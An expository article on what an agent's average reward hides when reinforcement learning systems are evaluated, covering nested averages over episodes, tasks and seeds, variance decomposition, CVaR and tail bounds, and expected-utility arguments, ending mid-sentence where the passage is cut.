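# What average reward leaves out when reinforcement learning systems are evaluated

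## How an average reward score is built

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and a learning procedure adjusts the agent to increase the reward from later actions. Engineers use the method to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and large language models. They mostly judge a trained agent by its average reward, the mean of what it collects when it acts many times. This score combines averages over individual attempts, tasks and repeated training runs, so agents with equal scores can behave differently.

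### From one reward to one score

In *Memory or a Clock?*, for example, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained neural networks to find a red ball in a walled room on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells in front of it and has six actions, such as stepping forward, turning or picking something up. It receives no reward until it picks up the ball, and doing so at step $t$ gives a reward of $1 - 0.9\,t/32$. If it doesn't have the ball after 32 steps, the attempt ends with a reward of 0.

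An episode is one complete attempt at the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In this case, a network gives each action a probability, and the agent draws an action at random according to those probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. In the ball room, only one reward per episode can be nonzero, so the return equals that reward when the agent picks up the ball. An agent that picks it up at step 8 has a return of 0.775, and one that needs 24 steps has a return of 0.325.

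Many researchers discount later rewards, which gives the general formula

$$G = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_t ,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In a maze that Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, use as their teaching example, the exit pays 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that gets out in 15 to 17 steps has a return of about 0.85, and one that wanders for 200 steps has 0.13. Without discounting both would have 1. Even the sum over steps, then, contains a decision about how much delay matters.

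The return varies from episode to episode under the same policy. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to randomness in the choice of actions, the environment's responses and the rewards. The trained policy also varies from one training run to the next. A training run is one execution of the whole learning procedure from one random seed. In the ball room, the seed fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws of actions during learning. Each run lasts 200,000 steps and produces one trained policy.

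Reveron-Fonseca then ran each trained policy once on each of 64 test maps not used in training and took the share of successes as that run's score. This score leaves out part of the return even before averaging, because a ball found at step 8 counts the same as one found at step 24. The mean score over 30 runs, or 1,920 episodes per network, was 84.0% for an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and 58.9% for a smaller network without memory.

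In symbols, the score estimates a nested expectation:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{episode}}[\,G \mid \omega, m\,]\,\big]\Big].$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the training run and $m$ for the task or starting situation. The expectation over episodes averages out the luck of single attempts, the expectation over $m$ averages out the difference between easy and hard rooms, and the expectation over $\omega$ averages out the difference between lucky and unlucky training. Patterson and colleagues compare training runs to individual rats of one subspecies, which differ by nature (initial weights) and by nurture (the data each one happens to meet). Averaging over $\omega$ makes the number describe the algorithm that produces policies rather than one policy, but anyone who installs a single trained network gets one draw of $\omega$, not the average.

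Large comparisons add layers. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested variants of one algorithm on fourteen tasks. For most variants they drew 64 configurations of the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) per task, ran 3 or 5 training seeds for each, and played 50 evaluation episodes after each run. The mean score of such a variant is

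$$\bar{x} = \operatorname{avg}_{m}\,\operatorname{avg}_{h}\,\operatorname{avg}_{s}\,\operatorname{avg}_{e}\; x(m,h,s,e) ,$$

where avg is the plain mean over the index beside it, with $m$ for tasks, $h$ for configurations, $s$ for training seeds and $e$ for episodes. That makes 3,200 training runs and 160,000 returns behind one number. The returns need a common scale before anyone can average them across tasks, so Kleuker and colleagues set 0 at the lowest achievable return and 1 at the 95th percentile of the mean returns of all runs on that task. The choice of scale decides how much a gain on one task counts against a loss on another.

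The order of the layers doesn't matter when every layer is a plain mean with equal weights, but it does once a layer takes a maximum or a median. Kleuker and colleagues first found the best configuration for each task and averaged those peak scores. Then they averaged over tasks first and picked the single configuration with the best average. On the tasks with continuous actions, this change of order lowered the peak score of PPO, a standard algorithm used as a reference, by 38%, and that of their strongest variant by 14%. They also replaced the return inside the four averages with a 1 when it exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The result is the share of episodes above the threshold, and repeating this for all thresholds recovers the whole distribution of returns from the same data.

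Some scores also average over training time. Reveron-Fonseca measured the area under the learning curve, which gives policies from early in training as much weight as finished ones. By this measure, the LSTM's lead shrank from 25 points to about 6, because both networks did poorly in the first half of training.

### Describing a distribution

The return distribution of a policy gives the probability of each possible return. Its cumulative form is $F(z) = P(G \le z)$, the probability that an episode's return is $z$ or less. Suppose an agent plays ten episodes in the ball room: it fails twice and succeeds once at step 24, once at step 16, four times at step 8 and twice at step 4. The summaries below treat these ten returns as the complete distribution.

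| Quantity | In symbols | In words | Ten episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[G]$ | Sum of the returns, each weighted by its probability | 0.575 |
| Variance | $\mathbb{E}[(G - \mathbb{E}[G])^2]$ | Average squared distance from the mean; its square root is the standard deviation | 0.108 (standard deviation 0.33) |
| Quantile at level $\tau$ | $F^{-1}(\tau) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \tau\}$ | Value below which a share $\tau$ of outcomes falls | Median 0.775; 20% quantile 0 |
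| CVaR at level $\alpha$ | $\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du$ | Average of the worst share $\alpha$ of returns | CVaR 0.3 is 0.11 |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the lowest share of returns, or the highest share of costs, because high costs are bad. It describes a tail, the part of the distribution far out on one side. The lower tail of these ten episodes consists of the two failures and the slow success at step 24. Only the episode that ended at step 16 had a return near the mean of 0.575.

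### Where the variance sits

The law of total variance connects the layers of the score. If outcomes $Y$ fall into groups $A$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]\big).$$

By the law of total variance, total variance equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group means. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies this law to processes in which a run produces something and an evaluation then scores it. Reinforcement learning fits this description because a training run produces a policy, which is then scored. When scores are grouped by training run, the variance within a group is evaluation noise, and the variance between group means is real difference between runs.

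Someone who doubts that the training is reliable would group results by training run, while someone who wants to know where an agent fails would group them by task. Reveron-Fonseca grouped by both at once, and played every final policy three more times on every map to isolate the effect of random action draws. For the network without memory, the variance of a single episode's outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) splits into 0.131 from the action draws, 0.091 from some maps being harder for every run, 0.018 from particular runs having trouble with particular maps, and 0.003, about 1% of the total, from some runs being better overall.

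Averaging over the 64 maps shrinks the variance from the action draws and the run-by-map effects by a factor of 64. Map difficulty is common to all runs on the same test set, so it doesn't contribute to the differences between their scores. The variance from differences between runs stays at 0.003, which is nearly 60% of the variance between run scores, with 37% due to the action draws. Averaging over maps reduces only the variance that arises within a run, so a component too small to notice in single episodes can be the largest source of variance between run scores.

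These proportions come from one task, one algorithm and very small networks. They do not carry over to other systems, so researchers have to measure the split for each system. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained policies to control simulated robots from camera images and tested each policy on ten episodes. The noise from so few episodes was small compared with the differences between runs. In the fourteen-task comparison by Kleuker and colleagues, differences between tasks accounted for about 75% of the variance for some algorithms on continuous control and 24 to 45% for others.

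### Spread, standard error and ignorance about the mean

Across the 30 LSTM runs in the ball room, the standard deviation of the scores was 8.7 points. This is spread: it says how far a run typically lies from the mean. The standard error of the mean is a different quantity,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

with $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviation and $n$ for the number of independent runs. For the LSTM it is $8.7/\sqrt{30}$, or about 1.6 points, in keeping with the 95% confidence interval of 80.8 to 86.9% that Reveron-Fonseca reports. With 120 runs the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points, while the spread would stay near 8.7. Patterson and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of shaded band in published plots. A confidence interval closes in on the mean as runs accumulate. A tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of the runs themselves,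 settles at a fixed width. A narrow confidence band around a learning curve is thus no evidence that the runs resemble one another.

Repeating trials on the same scenes does not reduce the standard error much either. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) gives the variance of a robot's score on one randomly generated set of scenes as $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + B/J$, where $J$ is the number of repeated trials per task. More repetitions shrink $B/J$, the variance due to chance in individual trials. Reducing the effect of $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$, which comes from differences in difficulty between the generated scenes, requires generating more scenes.

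Reveron-Fonseca's version for $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ evaluations per map is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{map}}}{n_m},$$

where the map term $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}/n_m$ belongs in the sum only if the claim is about maps in general. Put in the components of the memory-free network, and its 58.9% carries a 95% margin of about ±2.7 points as a statement about the 64 test maps. As a statement about new maps the margin is about ±7.9 points, and no number of extra training runs would bring it below ±7.4. The same score is precise or vague depending on the population it is supposed to represent.

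Some agents also have their own uncertainty about the mean. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment and in the agent's choices, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing how the environment works. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it finds a door open and 0 otherwise, and its internal model gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that the door is open 70% of the time and that it is open 90% of the time. The expected return is 0.7 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. By the law of total variance, the predicted return has variance 0.16, of which 0.15 is the average chance variation under each hypothesis and 0.01 comes from uncertainty about the true mean. Enough visits to the door would remove the 0.01, but chance variation would remain because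 the door would still be open on some days and shut on others.

The uncertainty in a model's prediction, like the standard error, shrinks as data accumulates. But the standard error describes an average computed from observed scores, while a model's prediction can be very uncertain for a policy that nobody has tried yet. A wide distribution in a paper may show either that outcomes vary or that the estimate of their mean is uncertain, and these problems require very different remedies.

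### Two uses of "average reward"

Everything so far concerned the mean return per episode. In another part of the literature "average reward" means the long-run reward per step,

$$\rho^{\pi} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big],$$

which *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes as the quantity the agent optimises. It suits systems that never stop. *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence* (2025) names queues and network scheduling, where operators care about steady delay or throughput and no natural episode exists. Schwartz's R-learning, an early algorithm for this objective that *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) reviews, keeps a running estimate of $\rho$ and learns from how far each reward lies above or below it. The limit need not exist for every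 policy, as *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) notes, so theorists add assumptions that guarantee it.

If an episode ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$ and the agent then starts afresh, episodes last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that the long-run reward per step then equals $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted return, so both measures rank policies the same way. When the policy affects how long episodes last, reward per step and return per episode can rank policies differently. For example, a policy that earns 1.0 in 20 steps has a higher return per episode than one that earns 0.9 in 10 steps, but a lower reward per step.

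They can also disagree because an episode has consequences for later ones. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot for good. The safe route takes 20 steps. An intact robot averages about 89 points per trip on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route makes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip. The direct route's long-run average is therefore zero points per step, compared with four for the safe route.

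## What the mean fixes and what it leaves open

Infinitely many return distributions have the same mean. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical robot cook. One policy makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, about once a week. A second policy makes a slightly plainer breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, though most people would prefer the second.

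### Three policies with a mean of 70

Suppose policy A returns 70 in every episode. Policy B returns 100 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Policy C returns 72 with probability 0.99 and −128 otherwise. All three have a mean return of 70, since 0.7 × 100 = 70 for B and 0.99 × 72 − 0.01 × 128 = 70 for C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Median | 70 | 100 | 72 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 45.8 | 19.9 |
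| CVaR 0.1 | 70 | 0 | 52 |
| CVaR 0.01 | 70 | 0 | −128 |

The 52 in C's column is the average return of the worst 10% of C's episodes. These are the 1% that return −128 and another 9% that return 72, which gives (0.01 × (−128) + 0.09 × 72)/0.1 = 52. Averaging every return at or below the 10% quantile would give 70 instead, because that quantile is 72, C's highest return, and the average would therefore include every episode. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) use the title term for CVaR and apply it to financial portfolios, with losses as positive numbers. Their formula subtracts the excess when more than the chosen share of outcomes lies at or below the quantile.

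B and C change places depending on the summary. B has the higher median, but C has the smaller standard deviation and the better CVaR 0.1. At CVaR 0.01, B is ahead again. The crossing point between the last two rows follows from the formulas. For every level $\alpha$ from 0.01 upwards,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = 72 - \frac{2}{\alpha},$$

while B's CVaR is 0 up to $\alpha = 0.3$ and $100 - 30/\alpha$ above it. The two are equal at $\alpha = 1/36$, or about 2.8%. Anyone who judges by a smaller share of worst episodes prefers B, and anyone who judges by a larger share prefers C, until at $\alpha = 1$ both values equal the mean.

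Quantiles are even more sensitive to the chosen level. C's quantile jumps from −128 at the 1% level to 72 at the 1.1% level, while its CVaR moves only from −128 to about −110. Acerbi and Tasche's companion paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warns of such jumps in quantiles when the possible outcomes are discrete.

In *Increasing Risk*, Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970) ask more generally when one random quantity is more variable than another. One of the four intuitive answers they start from is that the more variable quantity equals the other plus noise. B is A plus noise that adds 30 with probability 0.7 and subtracts 70 with probability 0.3. C is also A plus noise, but neither B nor C equals the other plus noise, so two cautious users can disagree about which is better. A user who minds only negative returns would prefer B, whose average shortfall below zero is 0, compared with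 1.28 for C. A user who minds every return under 70 would prefer C, whose average shortfall below 70 is 1.98, compared with 21 for B.

*On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) gives a step-by-step construction for the cases where cautious users agree. If two simple lotteries have equal means and no risk-averse person would prefer the second, a series of steps turns the first into the second, each moving probability outwards without changing the mean. No such series turns B into C or C into B.

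Researchers who study risk build test environments around this kind of conflict. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) uses five tasks in which the action with the best mean differs from the action with the best CVaR. One is a maze where a short path passes a guard who may impose a severe penalty, while a longer path is entirely safe. The designers built the conflict into these tasks, so the results show that it can occur but not how often it does.

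Adding a measure of spread doesn't always reveal the difference either. Flageat and colleagues recommend the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the returns from their median, because a few outliers barely change it. But 70% of B's returns equal its median of 100, so its median absolute deviation is 0, the same as for A and C. It would also be 0 for the robot that burns the eggs, if every superb breakfast earned the same return. The median absolute deviation is 0 whenever most episodes earn the same return, however bad the others are.

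### What follows from the mean and the range

The mean implies more once the lowest and highest possible returns are known. Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 100 and their mean is 70, so that episodes fall short of 100 by 30 points on average. An episode that returns 20 or less falls short by at least 80. If a share $p$ of episodes does this, they alone contribute at least $80p$ to the average shortfall, so $80p \le 30$ and $p$ is at most 37.5%. For a highest possible return $U$ and any threshold $a$ below it,

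$$P(G \le a) \le \frac{U - \mathbb{E}[G]}{U - a}.$$

*Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar, 2019) calls this the reverse Markov inequality and applies it to an exam: if the mean mark is 75 out of 100, at most half of the students can have 50 or less. The bound can't be tightened without further information, because a policy that returns 20 in 37.5% of episodes and 100 in the rest reaches it with a mean of exactly 70. For a threshold of 0, the bound is 30%, which is B's failure rate. The inequality also implies that the median is at least 40, because at least half of all returns lie at or below it.

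A limit on the variance follows from the fact that $G(100 - G)$ cannot be negative when $G$ lies between 0 and 100. Hence $G^2 \le 100\,G$, and taking expectations gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}[G^2] - 70^2 \le 100 \times 70 - 4{,}900 = 2{,}100 .$$

For returns between 0 and 100 with a mean of 70, variance is largest only when every return is either 0 or 100, as in B. B also has the lowest CVaR possible at every level for that range and mean. The worst tenth of episodes can therefore all return 0 even when the mean is 70.

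If returns lie between $L$ and $U$ and have mean $\mu$, their variance is at most $(U-\mu)(\mu-L)$. On a scale from 0 to 100, a mean of 50 allows a variance of up to 2,500, and up to 62.5% of episodes can score 20 or less. With a mean of 99, the variance is at most 99, and at most 1.25% of episodes can score that low. A high average on a bounded scale is therefore much stronger evidence about individual episodes than an average in the middle of the scale.

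Even without a floor on returns, the ceiling limits how many episodes can be bad, since the proof by Abhishek and colleagues doesn't require positive returns. But without a floor, nothing limits how bad those episodes are. C belongs to a family of policies that return 72 with probability $1-p$ and $72 - 2/p$ with probability $p$. The mean is 70 for every $p$, but the variance is $4(1-p)/p$, which grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. At $p = 0.0001$, the rare return is −19,928 and the variance is about 40,000, compared with 396 for C. An evaluator who runs 100 episodes of that policy has a 99% chance of seeing only returns of 72.

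Without an upper bound on returns, the mean doesn't even put a useful limit on the share of bad episodes. A policy that returns 7,000 in 1% of its episodes and 0 in the rest also has a mean of 70.

The reward function often bounds the return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. But these bounds can be too wide to be useful. If the designers add a single penalty of up to 1,000 points for a crash, the lowest possible return drops to −1,000, and the maximum possible variance at a mean of 70 rises from 2,100 to 32,100, even if the agent never crashes.

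A known variance can substitute for a known range. Chebyshev's inequality states that

$$P(|G - \mu| \ge a) \le \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{a^2}.$$

For C, Chebyshev's inequality allows at most 1.01% of returns to lie 198 points or more from the mean, and the true share is 1%. The bound is much looser for B, where it allows up to 84% of returns to lie 50 points or more from the mean. B's mean and range already imply that at most 37.5% of its returns are 20 or lower.

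### When the mean determines the whole distribution

On a single task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is the probability of success. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that this probability fixes the entire reward distribution. With success rate $q$, the variance is $q(1-q)$. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ succeeds (pass@k) is $1-(1-q)^k$, and the chance that all $k$ succeed (pass^k) is $q^k$. B is this case with success worth 100 points, so someone who knows that only 0 and 100 are possible can reconstruct B's distribution from its mean of 70.

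With partial credit, the mean no longer determines how often a policy fails. If an episode can return 0, 50 or 100, a mean of 70 is compatible with any share of 50s from 0 to 60%. At 60%, the remaining episodes all return 100, and the policy never fails outright.

The mean reward pooled over several success-or-failure tasks determines only the average of their success rates, not the rate on each task. An agent that averages 70% over ten tasks may have a 70% chance of success on each, or it may always succeed on seven and never on three. In both cases, one attempt at a randomly chosen task succeeds 70% of the time. But if that attempt fails and the agent tries the same task again, the second attempt succeeds 70% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

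Ramasubramanian and colleagues measured such a difference in models that learned to click the right element in a screenshot. They compared their training method, TailRL, with RLOO, which maximises the mean reward. Models trained with the two methods succeeded about equally often on the first click. Yet the smaller TailRL model needed 8 attempts per screenshot to match the success rate that the RLOO model reached with 1,024. If every screenshot were equally hard for each model, the two models would need about the same number of attempts, so their success rates must vary differently across screenshots.

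When policies differ only by a shift, the mean also determines the distribution, provided the shape of the noise is known. The return of such a policy is $G = \mu_\pi + \varepsilon$, where $\mu_\pi$ is the policy's mean and the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution for every policy. A policy whose mean is 5 points higher has every quantile and every CVaR 5 points higher, so all these summaries rank the policies alike. Flageat and colleagues call environments with this property homoscedastic and give the example of a faulty sensor that adds the same random noise to the reward whatever the agent does. In an environment without randomness, a deterministic policy always gets the same return, as A does.

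The sensor example also depends on episodes having equal length. If every step adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an episode of $T$ steps accumulates $T\sigma^2$, so a policy that takes longer has a wider return distribution. Other randomness can also change the spread. Flageat and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with noisy rewards, as well as random starting states and transitions. The median absolute deviation of the final policies ranged from 0.10 for one algorithm to about 80 for another. Noisy rewards alone therefore don't justify assuming that the policies' return distributions differ only by a shift.

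### What the mean discards

For rewards between 0 and 1, Ramasubramanian and colleagues express the mean as an area:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 P(r > \tau)\,d\tau .$$

The curve under the integral gives the probability that the return exceeds each threshold $\tau$. If the returns of A and B are divided by 100, A's curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 0.7, and B's is a rectangle of height 0.7 and width 1, so their areas are equal. The mean measures only this area. It doesn't show the shape of the curve, which includes the spread, the skew, the tails and any clusters of outcomes. It also doesn't show which situations produced which outcomes.

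How much the spread left out by the mean matters depends on the case. In another test of the four-legged robot, Flageat and colleagues varied only the basic conditions, such as the starting state, and ran each final policy 256 times. SAC, a widely used algorithm, had a mean return of about 7,270, compared with 5,160 for R-ES, which they had designed to keep returns close together. The spread, measured as median absolute deviation, was 1.70 for SAC and 0.11 for R-ES. R-ES came out ahead when they subtracted 2,000 times the spread from the mean, but it does so only if the multiplier is above roughly 1,300, and few users would give up that much return to reduce the spread by one point. With random disturbances to the robot's actions, the spread was 119 for SAC and 0.55 for R-ES, and a multiplier of about 17 is enough to put R-ES ahead.

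The variance also doesn't capture skew, the lopsidedness of a distribution. The mirror image of C is a policy that returns 68 with probability 0.99 and 268 otherwise. It has the same mean (70) and standard deviation (19.9) as C, but its rare return is far above the mean rather than far below it.

A difference between two means doesn't show which part of the distribution changed. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a spacecraft policy trained only for mean return with one whose training also penalised variance. The second policy's mean return was about a quarter lower, mostly because fewer successful high-risk inspections reduced returns at the top of the distribution. However, only 7.5% of its missions ended in a loss, compared with 12.9% for the first policy.

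When outcomes form clusters, almost no episode may have a result close to the mean. Ramasubramanian and colleagues asked a language model to speed up slow programs. The reward was the speedup, or 0 if the program was incorrect. Before training, 74.4% of attempts earned 0, 23.5% were correct but no faster and clustered at 1, and 2.1% were correct and faster. *RAMAC* (2025) plots the returns of a simulated running robot exposed to random hazards. One method's returns lay in a single high band, while another method, ORAAC, had returns in several clusters, with occasional episodes near or below zero.

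Each of these robot histograms combines 30 to 60 episodes from three training runs. The low cluster could come from policies that all fail now and then, or from one run whose policy fails often, and the pooled histogram cannot distinguish the two. The histogram is itself an average over situations:

$$F(z) = \sum_m P(m)\,F_m(z),$$

where $P(m)$ is the probability of situation $m$ and $F_m$ is the return distribution in it. Many different sets of $F_m$ add up to the same $F$.

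Suppose B controls a delivery robot. The robot may fail at random in 30% of episodes, or it may fail every time the floor is wet, which happens on 30% of days, and never otherwise. Both versions have the same histogram and a variance of 2,100. The law of total variance splits that figure into variance within each floor condition and variance between conditions. All of it is within conditions in the first version and between them in the second. An operator can get 100 in every episode from the second robot by keeping it indoors on wet days, but no such rule helps with the first.

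Separate histograms for each part of a reward can also hide how the parts vary together. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a test with two actions whose reward components have the same individual distributions, and therefore the same means. The actions differ only in whether the components tend to be high together or one at a time. For example, if a robot earns 0 or 1 for speed and 0 or 1 for care, each with equal probability, its total could be 0 or 2 under one action and always 1 under the other.

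Even episodes with identical returns can involve different behaviour. Flageat and colleagues imagine their breakfast robot fetching the ingredients by a different route each morning. The breakfast and the return stay the same, but a person sharing the kitchen cannot predict where the robot will be.

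## When the mean is enough for a decision

The mean can be enough for choosing between policies if the reward already measures how much each outcome is worth to the person choosing. In that case, a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s implies that a consistent chooser ranks policies by expected reward alone. The value of each outcome already reflects the chooser's caution, so a further penalty for spread would count it twice.

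### The argument from expected utility

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to reinforcement learning by treating whole histories of observations and actions as the outcomes. The chooser's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the chooser can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is indifference.
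- Transitivity: whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a preference survives mixing with a third option. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: there is always a break-even point. If someone likes apples best and chocolate least, some chance of an apple rather than chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

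Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function $u$ represents them in the sense that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)],$$

where $X \succsim Y$ means that the chooser likes X at least as much as Y. The preferences fix $u$ completely, apart from its zero point and its unit.

Continuity also provides a way to measure utility. If the best outcome has utility 100 and the worst has 0, an outcome has utility 70 when the chooser is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. Policies A and B from the previous section present this choice, since A always returns 70 and B returns 100 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the rest. If these returns are utilities, whoever assigned them already regards the two policies as equally good. A more cautious person would have given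 the middle outcome a higher number, perhaps 90, and A would have the higher mean.

Penalizing spread can favor a worse policy. Suppose an evaluator subtracts half the variance from the mean. A policy that returns 0 or 10 with equal probability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores −7.5. A policy that always returns 0 gets a higher score of 0, although it never does better than the first policy and does worse half the time.

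CVaR avoids that mistake but violates independence. For example, CVaR 0.5, the average of the worse half of returns, ranks a certain return of 4 above an even chance of 0 or 10, whose worse half averages 0. Now suppose a fair coin is tossed first, with heads returning 100 and tails giving a choice between the certain 4 and the gamble. Before the toss, the plan to gamble after tails has a CVaR 0.5 of 5, and the plan to take the certain return has a CVaR 0.5 of 4, so an evaluator using this measure plans to gamble. After tails, the same evaluator prefers the certain 4 and abandons the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

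Bowling and colleagues note that the independence axiom drew scepticism when the theorem was new. The completeness axiom also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* describes someone who has no preference between a military career and the priesthood, and still has none when the military salary rises slightly. Someone who was indifferent would choose the military after the raise. Such preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, with one option clearly better only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. An operator who can't say how much delay is as bad as an injury may have preferences like these, and no single mean would then rank every pair of policies.

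### From preferences to rewards

The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, extends the argument from single choices to behaviour over time. It holds that maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward can represent any goal or purpose. Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions under which this is true.

The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The designer can pay the agent the change in utility after each step, and these payments add up to the utility of the whole history. But most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. This requires a fifth axiom. In its undiscounted form, it considers two equally likely histories, one of which must begin with an extra step, and requires the chooser not to care which one. With discounting, an extra step at the start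 must shrink the difference in value between two histories by the discount factor. The five axioms together hold exactly when

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with step $t$ placed in front of it. The preferences may belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does, in which case the reward can depend on those extra observations.

Some understandable goals violate the fifth axiom. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for recognising them. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example in which the agent should take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state. A Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both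 states is also optimal.

Limits on average behaviour can also violate independence. For example, an operator may want the highest return from a robot that crashes in at most 1% of episodes. One policy earns 100 but crashes in 2% of episodes, so the operator rejects it in favour of a policy that earns 90 and crashes in 1%. If the operator mixes each policy half and half with a third that earns 50 and never crashes, the first mixture earns 75 with a crash rate of 1%, and the second earns 70 with a rate of 0.5%. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the operator now prefers the one that contains the rejected policy.

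### Rewards that do not measure utility

Designers often choose a reward because it is easy to compute or helps the agent learn, without measuring anyone's preferences between lotteries. Maximizing the mean of such a reward can then lead to a bad decision, even if the reward ranks all outcomes correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility gives the example of a walker who expects rain with a probability of 60%. If staying dry without an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with one has a utility of 5 and getting wet has a utility of 0, the expected utility is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but the expected utility is 4 for taking the umbrella and 4.4 for leaving it.

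The ball room reward from the first section implies such trade-offs. A success at step 24 earns 0.325 and one at step 8 earns 0.775, so an agent that always succeeds at step 24 has the same mean return as one that succeeds at step 8 in 42% of episodes and fails in the rest. Anyone who mainly wants the agent to find the ball would prefer the first agent, and would need a different reward.

Expected utility theory has a remedy, which is to convert each return $G$ into a utility $u(G)$ and average the utilities. But unless $u$ is a straight line, the mean of $G$ doesn't determine the mean of $u(G)$. Policies A and B, together with policy C, which returns 72 in 99% of episodes and −128 in the rest, all have a mean of 70. Other utilities reorder them:

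| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that return 70 or more | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| Episodes that return 72 or more | 0% | 70% | 99% |
| Episodes that return 80 or more | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Equivalent certain return, mild caution | 70 | 58 | 66 |
| Equivalent certain return, strong caution | 70 | 24 | −36 |

The first three rows apply a pass mark, which gives a utility of 1 to returns at or above the mark and 0 to the rest. The last two rows use the concave utility $u(G) = 1 - e^{-G/k}$, with $k = 100$ for mild caution and $k = 20$ for strong caution. They show the certain return that has the same expected utility as the policy. With strong caution, C's rare return of −128 outweighs its other returns combined.

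CVaR comes close to being an expected utility. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat it as one that counts only shortfalls below a reference point $c$, together with a search for the best $c$. In the notation used here,

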